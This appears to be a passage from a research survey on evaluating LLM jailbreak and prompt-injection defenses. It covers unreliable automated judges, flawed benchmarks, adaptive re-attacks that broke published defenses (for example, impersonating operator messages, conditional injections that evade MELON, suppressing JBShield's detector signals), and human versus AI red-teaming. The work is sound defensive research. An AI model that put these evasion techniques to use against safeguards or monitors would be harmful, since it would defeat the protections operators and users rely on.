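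An outside group can also repeat a test that designers ran on their own defense. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces and extends the designers' adaptive test of Progent, a defense that restricts what an agent may do. It runs the test on a model with public weights.

### Reducing noise in the measurements

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges make results so noisy that researchers often cannot tell which of two defenses is better.

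Common jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some papers use as few as 40 requests, often without explaining how they chose them. Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets, and they want authors to use either a whole dataset or the same fixed subset as everyone else.

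Small technical choices also affect measured attack success. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in five setups that a careful researcher might choose. The setups differed in conversation format, the tokens the attack could use and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Attack success ranged from 71% to 85%. In a separate test, mishandling one invisible whitespace token cut success by 28%. A designer who made that mistake could easily credit the drop to the defense. Some of the same researchers later released *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with 13 judges from earlier work and corrected versions of common attacks.

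Beyer and colleagues also ask authors to:

- document these technical choices
- compare attacks at equal effort or equal success
- sample several answers to each prompt, as a real chatbot's users would receive, instead of testing only the model's most likely answer
- report how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to pop a balloon by stabbing it

Beyer and colleagues' closing list does not ask for defense-aware attacks. This is a serious gap, because reducing noise does not make a weak attack stronger. With 1,500 requests instead of 150, the interval above would narrow to roughly 47.5% to 52.5%, but it would still apply to the same attack. Beyer and colleagues are aware of the problem and describe R2D2, a model trained against GCG. It held up fairly well against other attacks that push for the same opening words but remained vulnerable to PAIR,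 which rewords the request. A designer could follow every item on the list and still miss a weakness like this by testing only attacks that resemble GCG.

### Checking the judge

Nasr and colleagues warn that the automated judges used to score responses are also machine-learning models, so an attack can succeed by fooling the judge instead of the model under test. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

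*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on judges. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, using responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, the judges did only slightly better on average. One judge scored 45% on Llama's answers to plain harmful requests. Earlier studies that found close agreement between judges and people did not account for the odd text that attacks often produce.

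These figures exaggerate how bad judges are in ordinary use. To save labor, people labeled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the easy cases, such as plain refusals, which make up most responses.

The errors still matter because some attacks produce so many responses. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, and with that many tries a judge is likely to flag at least one harmless response as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. If an attack has a reported rate of 80% and the judge's precision on its responses is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

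False alarms make a defense look worse than it is. A defense paper is more likely to mislead readers when the judge misses successful attacks. Schwinn and colleagues could not measure how often that happens, because nobody labeled the responses that the first judge had passed as harmless. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a designer uses the same judge to filter the defense's responses and to test the defense. The filter blocks everything the judge would flag, so the defense gets a perfect score even if it lets harmful responses through.

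Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defense. When they compared two popular judges on 5.3 million responses, the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. Using several judges would reveal such disagreements, but Schwinn and colleagues found that judges sometimes agree almost unanimously and are wrong, so the human check is more valuable. In a defense paper, the human check should include responses that the judge rated harmless. Even if a check of 100 such responses finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which matters if the paper reports 1% attack success.

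### Saying what the tests cover

Prompt-injection researchers have paid particular attention to benchmarks, since a flaw in a benchmark affects every paper that uses it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench gave agents the attacker's tools even when the agents had not selected those tools, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate on an undefended model fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the task became impossible whether or not the agent obeyed the attacker.

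Under their guidelines, benchmark designers should therefore avoid interfering with the agent's choices, preserve the information it needs and check whether it achieved the user's goal. Benchmarks should report attack success and how often the agent completes its task with and without an attack, and they should include stronger adaptive attacks. A fixed set of prompts cannot adapt to a defense, but a benchmark can include a program that searches for attacks on a given defense.

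Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, address designers of defenses directly. They classify prompt injections by nine properties, including whether the instruction is hidden from the user, whether it waits for a condition and whether it changes the agent's memory. One of the nine benchmarks they examined contains 208,095 different attacks but only four scenarios. Of the 144 possible pairs of categories from two different properties, 19 appeared in none of the benchmarks.

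Their checklist tells designers to:

- state the facts about the system that readers need to classify an attack, such as which sources it trusts and what it remembers
- state where the defense intervenes and which properties of an attack it could affect
- report which categories and combinations they tested
- state which categories they assume are out of scope
- generate extra test cases for categories that existing benchmarks neglect

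Chang and colleagues tried the last item on 40 AgentDojo tasks with a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the original attacks worked, even without a defense. They then had another model rewrite each attack to take effect only under a certain condition, stay on the user's topic and change only the content of an action or answer. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and eight against an agent using MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request and checks for the same tool calls. An instruction triggered by a particular user request can stay inactive during that rerun. Because the two counts differ by one attack, they suggest only that MELON gave little protection here. One attack succeeded against CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data, but the agent using it completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks.

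The rewriting model received no information about the defenses. The checklist does not include adaptive attacks, so a designer could complete all five items using only generic ones. But a paper that follows the checklist makes a definite claim that an outside attacker can test fairly.

### The items side by side

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, comes closest to proposing a full reporting requirement. It calls for every defense report to include a table with eight required columns: harmful responses, usefulness on ordinary tasks, refusals of harmless requests, whether the attack was adaptive, the number of attempts and turns, validation of the judge, added computation or delay, and the model version. The table below compares the main items in these proposals with practice in image research.

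| Item | Flaw it catches | Who proposes it for language models | Image-classifier counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A broad claim based on narrow tests | Chang and colleagues, as tested and excluded categories | The same request, with an exact limit ε |
| Defense-aware attack | An attack that fails because it suits a different defense | Nasr and colleagues; Jia and colleagues; Bhagwatkar and colleagues; *PIArena* | Guidance from 2018 and 2019 |
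| Diverse attacks | A defense that stops only familiar attacks | Jia and colleagues; *PIArena*; Chang and colleagues | The 2019 checklist; AutoAttack's four attacks |
| Convergence check | An attack that stopped too early | Beyer and colleagues, in part, by asking for success at different levels of computation | More steps must help, and an unlimited attack must succeed |
| Budget | A comparison between unequal attackers | Beyer and colleagues; *EvalSafetyGap* | Attack settings, such as the number of steps |
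| Human testers | Weaknesses that programs miss | Nasr and colleagues | None; programs did better than people |
| Access | Mistakes that only outsiders would find | Nasr and colleagues | Release of the trained model and code |
| Utility cost | Safety gained by refusing or failing ordinary tasks | Jia and colleagues; Beyer and colleagues; Bhagwatkar and colleagues; *EvalSafetyGap* | Accuracy when nobody is attacking |
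| Checked judge | Miscounted successes | Nasr and colleagues; Beyer and colleagues; Schwinn and colleagues; *EvalSafetyGap* | None needed; a program compares labels |

The requirements on defense-aware attacks, outside access and lost utility apply to language models with little change. The threat model no longer has an exact limit, which weakens the convergence check. An image attack with no limit should always succeed, but a text attack is not guaranteed to. The nearest substitute is to run the attack on the same model without the defense. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended model is almost no evidence that the defense works.

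Language models also lack an equivalent of AutoAttack, according to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026). The paper explains that attacks written by hand for one defense are rare because they take so much work. It proposes an attack that trains a language model on feedback from the defended system and needs no changes for each defense. Such an attack could serve as a shared minimum test, as AutoAttack did, but it is not adaptive in the sense used for image defenses. Even a good standard attack would need a judge whose accuracy has been checked, because automated judges overstated success rates by up to 213% in the paper's human study.

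### Whether every paper should meet the same standard

The main argument for a uniform standard is that it would make results comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that nobody can rank current defenses, because researchers tested them with different levels of access and different budgets. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, standardizes the whole procedure, from the choice of attacks to the grading of responses. Its designers want it to be a stable reference point for later evaluations, and they think jailbreak benchmarks can inform decisions about releasing and regulating models as well as research.

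Beyer and colleagues present several objections to their own proposals. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so requiring larger datasets would make it harder for small academic groups to take part. Small samples can be enough when the effect is large, as when one team used about 50 requests to show that attacks tailored to each model reached very high success rates. Language is ambiguous, so imperfect judges that researchers keep improving may be the only practical option. Image generation also advanced quickly despite much-criticized measures of quality.

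The argument about small samples is stronger for attacks than for defenses. An attack that succeeds on 45 of 50 requests clearly works. If an attack fails on all 50, its true success rate could still be about 6%, and a different attack might do far better. The comparison with image generation is also weak, because nobody was trying to make those systems fail. Robustness research on image classifiers is a closer precedent, and Beyer and colleagues themselves partly blame faulty evaluations for its slow progress.

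Designers could also build their defenses to pass a fixed test. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing these defenses is more like computer security, where experts write an attack for each system, than image research, which has strong standard attacks. Rando and colleagues' advice to judge papers by their purpose also counts against a single rule, since showing that a deployed product is vulnerable does not require the formal precision of a scientific study.

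These objections apply mostly to uniform tests and much less to uniform reporting. A small group can fill in a table with its budget, how it adapted its attacks and how it checked the judge, and the table doesn't prescribe a particular attack that designers could build a defense around. But a bare "yes" under attack adaptation would tell readers little, since the designers of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 could all have given that answer. Readers would learn more if authors stated what they thought was the defense's weakest point and how they changed the attack to exploit it.

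## What happened when published defenses were attacked again

Since 2024, several groups have attacked published language-model defenses with methods tailored to each one. Most of the defenses failed, including many that had looked almost perfect in their designers' own tests. How badly they failed depended a good deal on the strength of the new attacks. A few defenses of a different kind have held up so far.

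### Two early failures of safety training

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion adapted their attack to each model they tested, including R2D2, which had been trained to resist GCG. R2D2 was unusually sensitive to prompts containing examples of the behavior they wanted, and an attack using such prompts succeeded on every request. GCG does not produce prompts like that, so training against it had not taught the model to refuse them.

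Circuit Breakers failed the same year. Its designers had tested it with an attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. An attacker who holds the weights can adjust these numbers directly, which is easier than finding words with the same effect. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Schwinn and Geisler changed three things about that attack and reached 100% success on both released models. The designers had picked a demanding kind of test but run a weak version of it. The result did not show that chatbot users could get past the defense, because they can only type text.

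### One attack chosen for each of twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues showed that text inputs alone could break defenses. They attacked Circuit Breakers and eleven other defenses, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. They used four kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest for human attackers. Each repeatedly proposes attacks, scores them and uses the best to improve the next batch. For each defense, they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed.

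The researchers consider gradient attacks unreliable on text and used them only against RPO, a defensive prompt written by an optimizer. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they gave a language model with no safety training the methods section of the defense's paper, and it then wrote attacks on the defended system. It had 32 sessions per test case, with five tries in each, and received the system's response and a score after every try. The researchers used the scores to update the attacking model's weights, so its attacks improved.

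The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, eight versions at a time, with scores and feedback from a second model. It changed no weights and could send up to 800 queries per test case. Nasr and colleagues set generous limits because they wanted to know whether each defense worked at all, not how much effort it took to break.

Defenses that rely on safety training did very badly. Against Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to treat one part of its input as data rather than instructions. As in StruQ's original test, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to ignore injected instructions. Its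 designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time, and the median successful attack took 37 queries.

Defensive prompts also failed against most attacks. RPO let through 98% of the reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of the gradient attacks. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting and against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Among the filters, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through at least 90% of attacks on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard let through the fewest, 71%.

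The last group of defenses depends on a secret, which in Data Sentinel is a hidden key. The attacker had to pass the hidden-key check while making the model do a different task from the one assigned. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The attack made almost no progress at first and then improved suddenly, so a researcher who had stopped early would have judged the defense sound.

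The table gives the search results on AgentDojo for two of the models. "Fixed" is the success rate of one of the benchmark's standard attack templates.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed without attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
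| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. Anyone using it to test one of these defenses on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate and could easily have credited the defense. On Gemini, the template was enough to show that Spotlighting did almost nothing, but only the search exposed the weaknesses of PIGuard and MELON.

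Nasr and colleagues conclude that defensive prompts add no robustness. That seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference may be chance, since repeated runs of the search vary a lot. PIGuard did better, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

### Why training on a fixed set of attacks generalizes poorly

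A model can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks by ignoring instructions from untrusted sources, as its designers intend, or by recognizing the wording and layout of the training examples. The second method works just as well until an attacker words things differently. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the attacker kept the same goal but rewrote a command as a first-person story in the past tense, so that it no longer looked like an order.

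Nasr and colleagues found something similar. Most of their successful attacks on this group of defenses impersonated messages from the system's operator. They point out that in image research, adversarial training worked only when it kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then it protected only against the types of attack used in training.

Adding automated attacks to the training data does not necessarily protect a model against new attacks. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on fixed attacks plus others found by a reinforcement-learning attacker. Nothing rewarded the attacker for exploring further once an attack worked, and it settled on two templates. Against one family of attacks held out of training, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They treat this as a failure to generalize, but the average success rate across all five held-out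 families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Two of those families use the templates that the attacker had settled on, which may explain much of the improvement.

A later comparison in the same work supports the idea that variety in the training attacks matters. On 40 test cases, a search attack succeeded 23 times against the undefended model and 20 times against a model trained only on fixed attacks. It succeeded 7 times when the researchers rewarded the training attacker for finding new strategies, and 3 times when they also trained the model to check each action against the user's request.

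### Knowing the defense and attacking harder

Replacing a fixed prompt with an 800-query search makes the attacker much stronger, even if the attacker knows nothing about the defense. The attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defense rose from 0% to 75%. So the gap between fixed and adaptive results combines the effect of more searching with the effect of knowing the defense.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on 100 prompt-injection cases, with white-box access. They tested all eight on an agent running Vicuna-7B and six of them on one running Llama 3 8B. The defenses looked useful against plain injections. Adversarial fine-tuning, for example, cut the attack success rate on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. But once the researchers adapted the attack to each defense,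 every defense failed more than half the time.

The researchers also ran GCG against two of the defenses without adapting it to them. Perplexity filtering blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which catches the gibberish GCG produces. The other defense rewords incoming text, which tends to scramble a tuned string. The researchers switched to a method that produces readable text to get past the filter, and tuned a second string so that the first would survive rewording.

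| Defense and agent | GCG, ignoring the defense | Attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording, Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording, Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from optimized attacks by the same team on the same cases, so knowledge of the defense probably accounts for most of the difference. Zhan and colleagues also tried each attack on the other defenses, and it usually worked best against the one it was made for. The models were small, and the attacker had access few real attackers would have. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defenses or measure how the defenses affected ordinary tasks.

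Nasr and colleagues attacked the MELON defense on Llama 3.3 70B and succeeded 76% of the time with a search that had no information about how MELON works. The success rate rose to 95% when they gave the attacker the paper and code, so search alone accounted for most of the attack's success.

### Which defenses fixed tests flatter

He et al. (2026) ran the broadest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks, testing seven defenses on two small models. For each defense, they compared the most successful of several fixed attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across defenses was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

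| Defense | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The three defenses with the best results against fixed attacks did much worse under adaptive attack, while Prompt Sandwiching barely changed. Fixed tests also ranked defenses in the wrong order. PIGuard did better than Prompt Sandwiching against fixed attacks (first column), but under adaptive attack it failed on 20 of 40 cases, compared with 11 of 40 for Prompt Sandwiching.

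The size of the rise is less certain. To save computation, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 of the 420 cases used for the fixed attacks, choosing ones where a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. That choice inflates the second column, and the undefended model's rate also rose by 11 points.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield's designers tested their jailbreak detector against an adaptive attack and reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings. The detector checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful content and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. *Revisiting JBShield* notes that the designers did not describe the attack's objective in detail or release its code.

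The re-attack on Llama 3 8B went through several versions. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse got past JBShield's detector at most 6.1% of the time. The final version also suppressed the harmful-content signal and reached 53.4%. The jailbreak signal stayed strong in every case, but the detector flagged a prompt only when both signals were present. Against the part of JBShield that adjusts the model's activity instead of blocking the prompt, the final version succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

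These rates leave out requests for which the attack never produced a finished prompt. Of 100 requests, the final version produced finished prompts for 88 and succeeded on 47. An earlier version that targeted only the harmful-content signal also succeeded on 47, out of 94 finished prompts. The final attack therefore did no better than the simpler one over all requests, though either result refutes a claim of 0%.

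The same researchers then built a replacement that checks for unusual patterns across several model layers and text positions. They attacked it with full knowledge of its design, and the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and used 13 times as much compute. This result is much better than JBShield's, and the test is better documented, but the defense's designers still ran it themselves, as JBShield's designers did.

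### Defenses that held

The most striking result in a defense's favor is an output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but the scoring method made that result close to certain. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a model's hidden instructions, and the filter blocked any response that repeated text from those instructions. A response counted as a leak only if it repeated a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions, so the filter removed almost everything that could have counted.

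The attacker also used that score to decide which attempts to refine, so nothing steered it toward attacks that make the model encode or reword a secret. The paper acknowledges that both the filter and the scoring miss leaks of this kind. The result is good evidence only that a simple program reliably blocks exact copies of a secret.

One defense that failed in the same experiment placed security rules at both the start and end of the instructions. Over 25 rounds, only 0.4% of attacks caused leaks, all of them minor, but at round 277 the model leaked nearly everything.

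*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) concerns defenses that limit what an agent can do, regardless of what the model has read. Ordinary code checks each action against rules before it takes effect, so an attacker who fools the model still has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed. This is a good reason to expect such defenses to be stronger, but most of their published results come from fixed attacks.

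The paper proposes a protocol for testing these defenses. The attacker knows the rules and may optimize text against the checking program, forge the labels that mark data as trusted, trick the user into approving an action, or look for indirect ways to leak information. Researchers should report how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks for approval, and how much the checks slow it down.

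The first run was a limited test of Progent, which uses a language model to write and update its rules, on an agent running the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, written to persuade the rule-writing model to allow a malicious action. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

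An adaptive attack that does worse than a generic one is a warning sign, as it was in image research. The paper suggests that disguising the instruction as harmless may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. Taking the better attack in each of the three task groups gives an average attack success rate of 4.8%, a fairer estimate of what the two attacks can do together. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. The paper says a stronger attack might still succeed.

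Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defenses, including CaMeL, that plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. In most of their test scenarios, attacks on these defenses could not succeed because the injected text arrived too late to change the plan. They add that these defenses suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent can do. The failures of the twelve defenses they tested are therefore not evidence for or against this approach, which may be the most promising one.

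### What the failures can support

As in the 2020 study of image defenses, none of these researchers chose defenses at random. They also have less reason to publish a re-attack that fails, so the literature probably overstates how often defenses break. But the case for a publication norm depends on whether readers can tell a sound defense from a broken one by its results against fixed attacks, not on the failure rate. MetaSecAlign's 2% and PIGuard's 5.7% suggest that readers often can't tell from those results.

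Choosing a different attack for each defense is reasonable because a real attacker would do the same, but it makes success rates hard to compare across defenses and studies. MetaSecAlign failed 96% of the time in one study and at most 25% in another, which used a smaller model and a search attack with a quarter as many queries. This variation is a good argument against a fixed pass mark. If a conference accepted only defenses with an attack success rate below 10%, authors could get in more easily by testing their own defenses with weak attacks.

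A more serious objection is that adaptive attack results mix the effect of knowing the defense with the effect of trying harder. If a strong generic search accounts for most of an attack's success, as it did with MELON, then a rule requiring only that the attack be "adaptive" leaves out much of what determines the result. Authors could satisfy it with one handwritten template, as in the Progent test. The objection supports a more demanding norm, under which authors would also report how much effort they put into the attack and run the same attack on the undefended model.

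A defense that a determined attacker can break may still stop casual attackers. In the tests by He and colleagues, PIGuard cut the average success of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%. It also slowed the search attack by Nasr and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising the median number of queries in successful cases from 13 to 46. This may help a company that worries mainly about people pasting old prompts from the internet. It helps much less against someone with a script, who can send 46 queries in minutes. A jailbreak that one expert finds can also spread to people with no skill.

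A defense that stops only some attacks can still be useful, which is a strong reason for conferences not to require that it survive adaptive attack before they accept the paper, but a weak reason not to require authors to run the attack and report what happened. A company deciding whether to install PIGuard needs to know how well it stops old attack prompts, how easily a determined attacker gets through, and how many ordinary tasks it disrupts. A test with fixed prompts cannot measure the second of these.

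## Human red-teaming and attacker budgets

A rule that authors must attack their own defense still lets them decide who attacks it and how hard. Nasr and colleagues recommend human attackers and decline to limit the attacker's resources. Other researchers want every attack to stay within a stated budget, or want to measure a defense by the resources needed to break it. The choice of attacker and the choice of budget are connected, because human and automated attackers had very different numbers of attempts in the best-known comparisons between them.

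### The 2025 contest

Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, ten models and five defenses. Each challenge used one AgentDojo scenario, and participants wrote the injected text meant to hijack the agent. The seven highest scorers shared $14,600, including $8,000 for the winner. Participants could win another $200 for the shortest working prompt on each challenge.

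Participants broke every defense in the contest, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The researchers could compare participants with the automated search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), using up to 800 queries per scenario. In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one participant succeeded.

The 100% figure combines the attempts of everyone who tried. If 300 people attempt a scenario and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, even though each person would almost certainly fail. The search, by contrast, ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect repeated runs would help the search considerably.

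Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer, but only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. This comparison is still rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The contest still gives a good reason to use human attackers. The search found no attack in nine scenarios where a working one existed. Authors who had relied on the search alone would have counted those nine as successes for the defense. This reason holds as long as people find different attacks than programs do, even if they aren't better on average.

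Participants in the contest didn't know that a defense might be present, so it was not a fully defense-aware test. They could adapt only by watching how the system responded. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human attackers the details of every defense, and attackers with that information would probably have needed fewer attempts.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of these defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard is a filter, and blocking some attacks cannot make the others more likely to succeed, so the difference almost certainly comes from differences in who submitted attacks and which attacks they sent. The scoring rules also encouraged people to keep sending shorter versions of attacks that had already succeeded. A paper that uses human red-teaming should therefore report how many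 people took part, how long they spent, what they knew and which scenarios they broke.

### An earlier study with professional attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defenses built on Llama 3 8B against experienced human red-teamers, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request. If that attempt partly worked or a reviewer rejected it, up to two others could start afresh. The resulting collection, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts, including some from a separate biosecurity test.

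The table compares the human success rate with the share of requests on which at least one of six automated attacks worked. RR is the training method behind Circuit Breakers.

| Defense | People | Six automated attacks combined | Mean time per successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
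| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its designers' figure) | 16.5 minutes |

Human skill explains only part of these large gaps. People could hold a conversation over several turns, while the automated attacks had to succeed in one. The researchers also ran the automated attacks with default settings, without adapting them to the defenses. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two columns. Still, the table shows that a low success rate for generic single-turn attacks was a poor predictor of how a defense would fare against a patient person.

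The biosecurity test is a good example of how to count effort. The red-teamers tried to recover answers to 43 technical questions from a model trained to forget dangerous knowledge. Because they had no biosecurity training, Li and colleagues removed the 30-minute limit and ended the test after 240 total hours of work. The red-teamers recovered 51.2% of the answers, compared with 25.6% for the automated attacks combined.

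People spent 240 hours to get 22 answers (51.2% of 43), or about 11 hours per answer. The average successful submission took 20.5 minutes, but this figure makes the defense sound easier to break than it was. It is lower by a factor of more than 30 because it leaves out the time spent on failed attempts, which an attacker would also have to spend.

### What human testing costs authors

Under the procedure of Li and colleagues, testing one defense on 240 requests could take up to 360 hours, not counting review of the results. They write that large-scale human red-teaming is rare outside industry because of its cost. Companies can spend far more. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attribute the strength of the best-protected commercial models to more than a year of work on layered defenses. One Anthropic paper they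 cite, on filters called Constitutional Classifiers, has "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its title.

Researchers who recruit strangers to break a model also have duties to those people and to others. Nasr and colleagues told participants about the purpose and risks of the contest, collected no sensitive personal data and anonymized the rest. They also informed the companies whose models they used. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publishing their red-teaming conversations. A small university group could do all this, but it would need time and expertise as well as prize money.

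These costs are a strong argument against requiring a public contest for acceptance, but a much weaker one against advising authors to attack their own defense by hand, which requires no recruitment and can catch the worst failures quickly. Trying 20 harmful requests for up to 30 minutes each would take an author at most ten hours. Li and colleagues' red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against the strongest of their four defenses. If an author were a third as successful, at about 17% per request, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 98%.

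If ten hours of honest effort fail to break the defense, it is probably better than those four defenses were in 2024. Authors can make that effort easier to check by recording the hours, the requests and the most promising failed attempts. A colleague who didn't help design the defense would be an even better attacker, and involving one takes little extra effort.

### Whether AI attackers can replace people

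If AI attackers were as good as human ones, authors could get most of the benefit of human red-teaming without recruiting people. The search in the 2025 contest used Gemini 2.5 Pro and already beat two of the three people who attempted every scenario. Much stronger models are now available.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could change its approach based on the target's earlier responses, while the target treated each message as new. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues present these results as a reason to test with adaptive attackers.

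But some of that rise may come from repetition, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. A comparison with an attacker that made 15 tries without reading the responses would separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of trying again.

Jain and colleagues also found that three AI attackers together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Pooling therefore helps with AI attackers as well as human ones, and authors who use AI attackers should use more than one. All the attackers in these tests were language models, so the results don't show how AI attackers compare with people.

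FAR.AI's leaderboard provides a rare measurement of what human expertise adds. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques that a program can combine, such as inventing a persona or encoding the request. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer specified. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single combinations that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

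| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as the random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. But they mostly succeeded against the same models and in the same areas, so expertise reduced the number of attempts needed without exposing new kinds of weakness. However, the expert could only combine techniques from the list, and part of a specialist's value may be in inventing new ones.

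A strong AI attacker now probably does at least as well as a typical contest participant. It is much less clear whether it matches the best specialists, or a few hundred people at once. A norm could therefore require a capable attacker who knows the defense, and let authors choose between people and AI systems. Requiring human attackers would base the rule on a 2025 comparison that may already be out of date.

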